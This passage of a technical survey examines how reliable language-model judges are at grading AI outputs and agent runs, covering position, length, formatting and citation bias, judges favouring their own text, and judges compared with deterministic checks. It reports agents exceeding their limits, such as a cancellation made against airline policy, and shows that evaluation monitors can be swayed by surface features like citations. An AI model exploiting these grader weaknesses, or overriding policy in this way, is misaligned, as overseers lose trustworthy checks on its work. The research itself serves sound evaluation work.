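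Position bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.192. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model from April 2025, had the highest bias and also the highest repeatability in the study, at 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same month, had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. A judge that reliably picks the first answer will repeat its verdicts almost perfectly, so repeating an unchanged prompt can't detect position bias. Norman and colleagues advise checking any judge with repeatability above 0.95 for position bias above 0.10.

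The study also gives flip rates, the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the answer order changed. The table shows these figures for seven of the 17 judges.

| Judge (release) | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B (April 2025) | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
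| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 0.917 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |

Kimi K2.5 had a position bias of only 0.004 but changed its verdict on almost one pair in ten when the answers were swapped. Its reversals favoured the two positions about equally, so they cancelled in the average. Some of them are noise, because a judge with a repeatability of 0.917 sometimes changes its verdict on an identical prompt. A swap test therefore needs a control in which the experimenter repeats the prompt without swapping the answers.

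The bias figures are hard to reconcile with the flip rates. If every comparison had a winner, a judge that flipped on 18.9% of pairs could move the first position's share of wins by at most 9.5 points, but the reported bias for Qwen 3 8B is 19.2 points. The treatment of ties may explain the difference. The flip rates are easier to interpret, and by that measure Qwen is also the most order-sensitive of the 17 judges on MT-Bench.

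Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, where the correct answer is hard to identify, and the average rose from 9.9% to 17.3%. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often. They were also the two most accurate judges on that benchmark, which fits the model above, because the quality gap between two answers looks larger to a judge that can tell which one is correct.

Accuracy on one benchmark poorly predicted accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer. Its high rank on MT-Bench would therefore have been a bad reason to let it grade correctness. Norman and colleagues used one prompt template and switched off the models' reasoning, or limited it where they couldn't switch it off. Judges that reason before answering and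 models released since April may behave differently.

### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

In the same study, judges matched the human verdict on roughly 80% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but their kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. They write that with three balanced labels (A wins, B wins, tie), agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

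The arithmetic doesn't support this. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. With two equally common labels, kappa is 0.70. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%, which requires one label to be far more common than the rest.

More likely, the two numbers describe different sets of comparisons. The paper's agreement rate leaves out ties, while its kappa appears to include them. Judges and people disagree most on ties, since one side often sees a small difference that the other doesn't.

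Figures that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023 provide a check on the size of this effect. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties and on 66% with ties included. Assuming three balanced labels, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49. The total drop is 36 points, about half from including ties and half from correcting for chance, which is within the range of 34 to 41 points that Norman and colleagues report.

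Their RewardBench results also support this. RewardBench has no ties, so the usual formula works there. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the labels on 93.7% of pairs. With two balanced labels, the formula gives a kappa of 0.874, and the reported kappa is 0.873. The advice to report kappa is sound, but much of the MT-Bench gap comes from ties rather than from chance agreement. Anyone comparing an agreement rate with a kappa should compute both on the same items.

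### One judge, opposite biases

A judge's position bias can change direction between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same model leaned towards the second position. Among the 329 comparisons that *BayesJudge* classes as biased, the model picked whichever summary was shown second in both orders 273 times, and whichever was shown first in both orders 27 times.

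Claude Haiku 4.5 was more extreme. In 908 such comparisons, it picked the second summary both times in 794 and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, had only 142 such comparisons on the same summaries and a much weaker lean. Yet Haiku was one of three Anthropic judges whose position bias averaged just 0.020 in the audit by Norman and colleagues, so a team can't assume that a judge's published position bias will hold for the team's own task and prompt.

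Measured position bias also depends on the choice of test pairs. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no position bias, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Soumik calls the bias "negligible" in these models, which include Gemini 2.5 Flash. But identical answers are an easy case, because the judge only has to notice that they match. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that judges declared ties between identical answers but were inconsistent on answers that were merely similar.

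Judges are much less consistent when comparisons are close and subjective, even in recent work. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked eight judges to compare chatbot replies that contained advertising. On average, 31.4% of verdicts were inconsistent when the replies swapped places, and the rate was 24.4% even for the best judge. Inconsistent verdicts were more common when the advertisements were unlabeled (33.9%) than when they were labeled (28.9%).

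### Length, layout and citations

Verbosity bias is the tendency to rate longer answers higher than their content deserves. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

Recent studies disagree about how much of this bias remains. Norman and colleagues found it below 0.011 for all 21 judges and suggest that it is largely no longer a practical concern. Soumik tested five of the same models and found large effects in three. On a scale where +1 means always preferring the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers at −0.12.

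The models are the same, so the difference must come from the tests. Soumik used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, almost three times as long, and counted any verdict except a tie as bias. Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers and measured the effect of length statistically. Soumik's test exposes the bias better, but some of the expansions may have made an answer clearer, in which case preferring them would be reasonable. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen judges and found strong verbosity bias in cheap models and none in frontier ones.

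Layout had a larger effect than length in Soumik's experiments. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, but the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Readability therefore explains only a small part of the judges' preference.

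Agents often attach evidence to their work, such as source labels or a statement that they verified the result. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added such material to one of two answers with the same content. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Adding length without citations had a weaker effect, so the judges were responding mainly to the appearance of authority.

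In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool that automates tests like these. It changes the spacing of an answer, paraphrases it, lengthens or shortens it, or rewrites it so that the correct verdict flips. They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all released in 2024 or 2025. None was reliable on every benchmark. Changes to spacing and indentation hurt reliability more than changes to wording on two of the three benchmarks where they tested both.

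These results are preliminary because most tests used ten examples. The harness also counts how often the judge gives the expected score, so a judge that misgraded the original essay can fail the spacing test even if the spacing made no difference. This probably matters most for the student essays, which have six possible scores and were where the judges did worst. Comparing each judge's verdict before and after the edit would isolate the edit's effect.

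### What a tie costs

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. Suppose the better of two repairs wins 90% of the time when shown first and 70% when shown second, and the two verdicts are independent. The judge then picks the better repair in both orders 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7) and the worse one 3% of the time (0.1 × 0.3). The remaining 34% are ties.

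Wrong verdicts have fallen from 20% to 3%, but the judge now declares a tie in a third of the cases. The effect depends on how the team uses those ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the better repair scores 63% + 17% = 80%, which is the average of 90% and 70%, so a ranking based on average scores is unaffected. If the team discards the ties, the better repair appears to win 95% of the time, which exaggerates its lead. If the team has to choose one of the two repairs, a tie doesn't help.

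In the 2023 data from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 and the human judges both picked a clear winner in only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The rest included ties declared by either side and cases where GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped. The headline agreement of 85% therefore covers less than two thirds of the comparisons.

Swapping the order of the answers helps modestly. Soumik found that it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Combining the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, and both gains remained significant after correction.

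Instructions can also produce too many ties. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations skipped a necessary step in the evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. The judges graded the pairs under increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and almost all the other verdicts were ties. Under the strictest instruction, which required a tie whenever the answers were equally correct in substance, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time.

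The strict instruction reduced accuracy only when the differences between answers were moderate, and these are often the differences a team wants to detect when it compares two versions of an agent. A team would have missed this if it had tested the instruction only on equally good answers, where the citation bias disappeared, or on plainly wrong answers, where accuracy stayed at 93% or higher.

Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by splitting the work into two calls. The first call turned each answer into a neutral record of its claims and evidence, and the second compared the records. The three commercial judges then chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time. This cost five to six times as much as a single call. The first call also notes missing evidence, so it may already do part of the grading.

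### Order effects with a single trajectory

Judges often grade one agent run at a time, so there is no pair to swap, but the order of the score options can still affect the verdict. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests whether judges that choose a score from a list of described options favour particular places in the list. A simple swap can't balance five options, so the paper repeats the grading with the options rearranged until every score has appeared in every place equally often. If each score appears twice in each place, five options take ten gradings.

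A team can also test whether the order of evidence within its own prompt changes the verdict. In the web shop's case, the judge could read agent A's note before the code in one call and after it in another. Both prompts contain the same information, so if A passes in one and fails in the other, the order caused the difference. The test takes one extra call per run.

The steps in a trajectory, unlike the answers shown to a judge, can't be freely reordered. An agent has to read a file before it can sensibly edit it, and an error at step 3 leaves more time for recovery than the same error at step 30. Moving an error may therefore change the quality of the run, so any comparison of early and late errors needs gold labels for both versions.

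Dev and colleagues edited whole trajectories, but to change the correct verdict. They took 16 runs from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, and made one set of versions that broke the grading criteria and another that met them. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of the 16 violations, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each recognised 14. On the versions that met the criteria, Gemini was right on 12 and the others were each right on 15. Opus gave more false passes than the other judges and Gemini gave more false fails, but differences of three runs in 16 could easily be chance. The test was also laborious to make, because a model planted the violations and people had to correct 14 of the 16 resulting trajectories.

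### Do judges favour their own work?

Many teams use the same model for the agent and the judge, which raises the question of whether a judge favours its own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 score news summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people. All three favoured their own summaries most strongly over those written by people, which they also told apart from their own most easily. Across fine-tuned versions of the models, the better a version recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text.

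The result suggested that judges favour their own work because they recognise it, but a model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that a simple difference in scores reflects both bias and quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate the two. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but much of that preference was justified because the answers were correct. Harmful self-preference was concentrated on tasks that the judge had itself got wrong.

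Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, turn this split into a formula. A judge compares its own answer with a reference answer from another model, and gold labels say which is better. Let w be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better. Let e be the judge's average probability of voting for itself on those questions, and u the same probability on the questions where its answer is worse. Votes counted in e are earned and votes counted in u are unearned. The judge's overall bias is its rate of self-votes minus the rate it deserves:

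bias = (1 − w) × u − w × (1 − e).

Suppose a judge has the better answer on 70% of questions. It votes for itself on 90% of those and on 40% of the rest. It therefore casts unearned votes for itself on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of all questions and fails to credit its own better answer on 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. The overall bias is the difference, 5%, which is less than half the rate of unearned votes. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on u.

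Their main argument is that u doesn't measure self-preference either. Only questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior count towards it, so the judge may find them hard to grade, whoever wrote the answers. A judge that guessed on such questions would vote for itself half the time without any favouritism.

The missing control is an equally wrong answer by someone else. For each question on which the judge lost to the reference, Roytburg and colleagues found another model that had also lost to it. They had the judge compare that model's answer with the same reference, and subtracted:

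excess preference = P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for another model's losing answer).

If the judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time and for another model's wrong answer 37% of the time, the excess is 3 percentage points. The study averaged the two orders of each pair to remove position bias and used a paired t-test to check whether the average excess was above zero.

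### How much self-preference remained

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 comparisons across four earlier experimental set-ups. The judges, most of which date from 2023 or 2024, included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points except for the last column.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer | Cases |
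|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths (MATH-500) | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths (MATH-500) | 21.4 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Programming (MBPP+) | 50.1 | −0.4 | 107 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Programming (MBPP+) | 25.8 | 10.3 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Programming (MBPP+) | 38.7 | 9.0 | 63 |
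| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

On programming, the smallest Qwen model voted for its own faulty programs just as often as for other models' faulty programs, so its many votes for its own reflect difficulty spotting faults, not self-preference. The 72B model voted for its own faulty programs half as often, 26% of the time, but that was 10 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' faulty programs. A team concerned only with self-preference would wrongly reject the smallest model if it compared only how often each model voted for its own faulty programs.

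The published descriptions of the overall result are inconsistent. The abstract of the January 2026 version by Roytburg and colleagues says the confound "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%". The abstract on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted the paper, applies the same figure to "total self-preference probability mass". The lay summary there says the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. The body of the paper says uncertainty about hard questions accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference.

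The paper's table of results supports the version in the body. Each of its 54 rows covers one combination of judge and task and gives the percentage by which the control reduced the measured preference. The reductions average 89.6% without the four rows on news summaries and about 93.5% with them, so the 89.6% figure is an average reduction, not a share of instances. The other headline figure, that 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant, also refers to rows. An excess above zero remains significant in 28 of the 54, or 52%.

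The average percentage reduction is misleading here. In many rows the excess became negative, giving a reduction above 100%, and these rows offset the judges that kept a substantial preference. Llama 3.3 70B kept more than a third of its measured self-preference on the exam questions. On programming, Qwen2.5-72B kept 40%, and seven of the eleven judges still had a significant excess. Self-preference in these models was much smaller than earlier papers implied, but it was real, and it was largest in some of the most capable judges.

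The control is imperfect because two answers can both lose to the same reference while one is much better than the other. This may explain the odd results on news summaries, where GPT-4, a model from 2023, appeared to prefer other models' losing summaries to its own by about 20 points. The other summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better. Another language model, GPT-5.2, supplied the gold labels for this task. For the checkable tasks, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own, and again using only models of similar ability. Both repeats gave consistent but less precise results.

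*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had reported that asking the judge to reason first reduced harmful self-preference. With the new control, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects. On maths, the excess for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 without.

Newer work suggests that the question is still open. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably, even after adjustments for position and generous scoring. Hiding the authors' names made almost no difference, and the effect was about 8% smaller when judges could see the names, which is the opposite of what deliberate favouritism would produce. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect either.

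This design rules out differences in quality as an explanation, because every judge ranks the same answer. But it can't distinguish favouritism from factual error. If a model has learned incorrectly that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will include that claim in its answer and approve of it when grading, while outside judges mark it down. The model would show the same preference for another author's answer that contained the same mistake.

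### Relatives and similar models

There is evidence that self-preference extends to text from similar models, so using a different model as the judge may not avoid it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Wataoka and colleagues, in which judges favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next words the judge finds easy to predict. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, but so is writing by models with similar training. A judge with this preference would favour a similar model's answer even without recognising which model wrote it.

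*Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this by having judges from several model families grade the same answers, but never their own. It cites earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family, even when following a rubric, and models that behave like them. The preference isn't universal, since GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured Anthropic's models in the experiment by Han and Kim. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without any comparison answers from the judge's own family, and the results barely changed.

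Preference leakage is a less visible form of the problem. Developers often train a model on text that a stronger model has generated. If the stronger model or a closely related one later serves as the judge, it may favour the trained model for having picked up its patterns. Li and colleagues named the effect in *Preference Leakage* (2026) and treat it as a form of contamination. The agent and the judge may come from different companies, so a rule against self-grading wouldn't catch it. Buyers usually can't check for it either, because few developers disclose all the sources of their training data.

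*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model or model family for grading and keeping it out of every system under test. It adds that this may not be enough, because different models learn from overlapping text. Regrading the same runs with an unrelated judge is therefore a useful test. If an agent's lead disappears, the original judge may have been favouring it.

### Errors that judge and agent share

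A judge can mislead without favouring any agent if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it grades. If an agent gets 20 of 100 runs wrong and the judge passes 10% of wrong runs at random, two bad runs get through. But if half of the wrong runs come from a misconception that the judge shares, it passes all ten of those and still passes 10% of the other ten, so 11 bad runs get through.

A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the misconception. Two independent judges that each pass 10% of wrong runs would both pass only 1% of them, which is one run in 500 here. If both have the misconception, they both pass at least ten bad runs in every hundred, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

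A judge can also adopt a mistake from the work it is grading. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve some elementary maths problems when asked directly, but misgraded answers to them after reading an incorrect one. When asked to solve the problem before grading, it still failed in 6 of 20 cases, and in many cases its own solution repeated the error in the answer it was grading. Giving it a reference solution that it had written in a separate call, without seeing the answers, worked better. Newer models solve such problems easily, but an agent's trajectory contains far more material that could mislead a judge, including the agent's own explanation of why its approach is correct.

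The work on self-preference deliberately removes these shared errors from its results. This helps isolate whether a judge favours itself, but the errors still affect anyone who relies on the verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong exam answers 65% of the time. About 23 percentage points of that were specific to its own answers and the other 42 were not, but all of those votes were wrong. A team that wants to know how many bad runs will pass needs the uncorrected figure.

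A judge's errors are concentrated on tasks that its underlying model can't do, so testing it on tasks the model solves easily will make it look accurate. The test sample needs tasks that the model has failed, with gold labels from a source that doesn't depend on a similar model. In the web shop, a judge that treats a catch-all as good practice will pass agent B's repair regardless of which model wrote it. Opening a basket that contains an item without a price would expose the fault.

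## Judges and deterministic checks on the same agent runs

Most of the experiments on answer order and authorship used short answers to a single question. They show which errors come from the judge, but not how often a judge would reach the same verdict as a deterministic check on an agent's work. Measuring that requires grading the same runs with both, as Im did in November 2026.

Im used tau2-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service. A language model plays a customer, and the agent can look up and change an airline's or shop's records under a written company policy. Two agents, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, each attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. They did each task three times in each of four set-ups with different safeguards, for 2,160 runs in total.

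Four evaluators graded every run. The benchmark's scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with the gold outcome. A GPT-4.1-mini judge read the messages and tool calls and returned a pass or a fail. The third evaluator was the same judge with the company policy in its prompt. The fourth was a simple rule that checked whether the agent changed a record when the task required a change, and left the records alone when the task didn't.

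### A cancelled booking

In Im's main example, the agent cancelled an airline booking against company policy. The policy allows cancellations only under certain conditions, and nothing in the conversation showed that those conditions were met.

The benchmark fails this run, but the judge passes it. The rule also fails it and identifies the error as a change to the records when the task called for none. Without safeguards, this error occurred in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. Im suggests the gap may exist because many more of the airline tasks require a refusal.

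### What the judge let through

The judge nearly always repeated its own verdicts, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of the 2,160 runs. When they disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, but failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed.

To find out whether the benchmark or the judge was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the gold outcome or any evaluator's verdict. They assessed whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the records or leave them alone. Their labels on the first question matched the benchmark's scoring on 81.8% of runs and the judge's verdicts on 58.4%. These figures imply that they agreed with the benchmark in roughly three quarters of the cases where it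 disagreed with the judge. The benchmark's scoring makes mistakes too, and AgentRewardBench (2025), a study of web agents that Im cites, found that rule-based checks undercounted successes.

Im's false-pass figure for this judge, 39.9% of all runs, amounts to about 92% of the wrong ones.

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a forbidden change like the cancellation. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt. Im had shortened long transcripts in the main experiment, which could have hidden the evidence, so the judge graded the labelled runs again using the full transcripts. It passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it. But the judge may not be worse at catching forbidden changes than other errors. A judge that passed 92% of wrong runs at random would pass all 11 about 42% of the time.

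Other work on the same benchmark supports the same conclusion. According to Im, Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well judges could tell failed runs from successful ones in 9,876 trajectories. No judge scored above 0.65, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### What a one-bit rule can check

The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes without calling a model, but Im's definition guaranteed that result. Im defined the 11 as runs in which people judged the agent's decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the task didn't expect. The rule fails every run with an unexpected change.

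The 53 runs in which people judged the decision about the records wrong are a fairer test. The benchmark's scoring marked 40 of them as failures, the rule 24 and the judge 8. The rule would pass an agent that moved a passenger to the wrong flight, for example. In 25 of the 29 runs that it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

The rule also requires knowing in advance whether a task calls for a change. In tau2-bench, this information comes from the gold outcome. Im suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request. This would work for a request to check an order's status, which should never change a record. But it wouldn't work for cancellations, because the airline allows some and forbids others. Somebody would first have to apply the policy to each customer's booking, which is the step the agent got wrong.

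### Stronger judges, with and without the policy

Im then had two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the 120 labelled runs with full transcripts. The first two columns of figures below show false passes as a share of the wrong runs and false fails as a share of the right runs, converted from Im's shares of all runs. "Fully correct" runs are those that people approved on all three questions.

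| Grader | Wrong runs passed | Right runs failed | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89% | 2% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 89% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 79% | 8% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 0 | 40 |
| One-bit rule | 50% | 3% | 0 | 2 |
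| Benchmark's own scoring | 16% | 20% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-4.1 passed somewhat fewer wrong runs than GPT-4.1-mini but failed more right ones, so its overall agreement with people was about the same. Without the policy, Sol agreed with people on 73.7% of runs, clearly better than GPT-4.1-mini's 60.4%, while the one-bit rule agreed on 76.6%. The difference between Sol and the rule is well within the margin of error, but the rule passes half of the wrong runs and hardly ever fails a right one, while Sol makes both errors fairly often. Sol also passed 6 of the 11 runs with forbidden changes, a higher share than for wrong runs in general, but 11 runs are too few to show that it misses such changes more often.

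With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures. If the airline used this judge to approve each run, it would block most of the correct ones. If the airline knew both error rates, it could correct an agent's average score, but it still couldn't tell which of the failed runs were correct.

Im didn't test why the policy had this effect. The policy contains many conditions, and Sol may have marked runs as failures when their transcripts didn't show that every condition was met. The same document barely affected the weaker judges but made the stronger one far too strict, so a team can't assume that more information will improve a judge.

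These results come from two customer-service domains, one vendor's models and one basic prompt. The main judge was a small model from April 2025. The same model also powered one of the agents and the simulated customer, so the judge may have been prone to some of the same errors as that agent. Im and a colleague at the same company were the two annotators. They settled 80 of their 360 labels by discussion, though the main results held when Im left those labels out.

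The policy compliance labels are the weakest. The annotators' kappa on that question was only 0.306, and Im doesn't rank the evaluators on it. Always answering "compliant" would have matched 68.8% of the labels, and none of the four original evaluators matched more.

### Judges that check one criterion at a time

Judges have done much better on narrower questions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on the RuVerBench benchmark. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an agent's output with a single criterion, and the judge decides whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 items and full coding-agent trajectories in the other 843. Two groups of annotators labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4% (a kappa of 0.808) and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

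The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
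| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges were about as accurate as people. The comparison may favour the people, because the human scores probably come from the annotators whose labels went into the gold standard. On the same measure, the judges in Im's study would score about 55 (GPT-4.1-mini), 73 (GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy) and 63 (Sol with the policy).

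Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some depended on subjective preference or on information the judge wouldn't have, and others combined several conditions. The scores therefore apply to clear criteria that a judge can check against the material it is given, and a team's first draft of a rubric may well be less clear.

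Errors on single criteria also add up when a run has to meet every criterion. If a judge were right on 89.4% of criteria and its errors were independent, it would grade all ten criteria in a rubric correctly on only about a third of runs.

Peng and colleagues identified two common errors. Judges accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and they added requirements that weren't in the criterion. In an example based on a real item, a user asks a coding agent to copy a secret key from a file. The agent refuses, but mentions its rule against exposing secrets, which it had been instructed not to reveal. The criterion is whether the agent kept its instructions private. The judge passes the run because the agent was right to refuse, even though it revealed the rule.

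Strong judges tended to make different mistakes. On average, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories, so a second judge from another company might catch many of the first one's errors. Asking one judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helped less, because repetition can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes.

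### Near-perfect agreement, with one judge

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported even closer agreement on a benchmark of 842 professional tasks in areas such as software, business and design. Each task has criteria for the finished work and for how the agent carried out the task. The judge was GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and it could inspect both the trajectory and the files the agent left behind.

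Li and colleagues compared this judge with human judgments on Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at 50 of the tasks, which involved 941 decisions. The judge and humans agreed on about 96% of them, with a kappa of about 0.90. The judge graded everything twice, and its two runs differed from each other on 31 decisions, almost as many as the 34 and 32 on which they differed from the human judgments.

The judge's totals were also close to the humans'. When Opus had access to written instructions for the type of work, humans found that it met every criterion for the finished product on 54% of tasks. The judge's figures were 52% and 56% in its two runs.

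This result may not generalise far, because the human comparison covers a single agent and GPT-5.5 also generated the tasks and drafted the criteria. Two experts edited the drafts, but these criteria may still be easier for GPT-5.5 to apply than criteria somebody else wrote.

Li and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade three agents on the same 50 tasks. It ranked them in the same order as GPT-5.5 but graded more harshly. For Opus with instructions, the average share of product criteria met was 82.2% under GPT-5.5 and 78.0% under Sonnet, while the share of tasks on which it met all of them fell from 52% to 30%. The second gap is larger because one failed criterion fails the whole task. Opus's lead over GLM-5.2 in the share of tasks with all criteria met also shrank, from ten points to two. Either judge could have been used to rank these agents, but only GPT-5.5 came close to the success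 rate that people found.

### Losing track and giving too much credit

A judge can be accurate on one question about a run and unreliable on another. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges from 2025 on 200 runs by coding agents. Three annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each run, and the majority answer was taken as correct. The table gives the share of runs on which each judge agreed with the majority.

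| Judge | Did the agent read the right files? | Did it leave the computing environment alone? | Did it avoid wasting resources? | Did it do what the task required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 70.5% |

All three judges were poor at deciding whether the agent had done what the task required, which is usually what a developer most wants to know. Do and colleagues attribute this to long logs, because the judge has to follow every action and work out the combined result. But the judges answered all four questions about the same runs, so length alone can't explain why Gemini's agreement fell from 96.5% to 72.0%. The judge could answer the question about files by comparing the log with a list of files the agent should have read, whereas the question about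 the task required it to combine evidence from the whole run.

These are plain agreement rates, not corrected for chance, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

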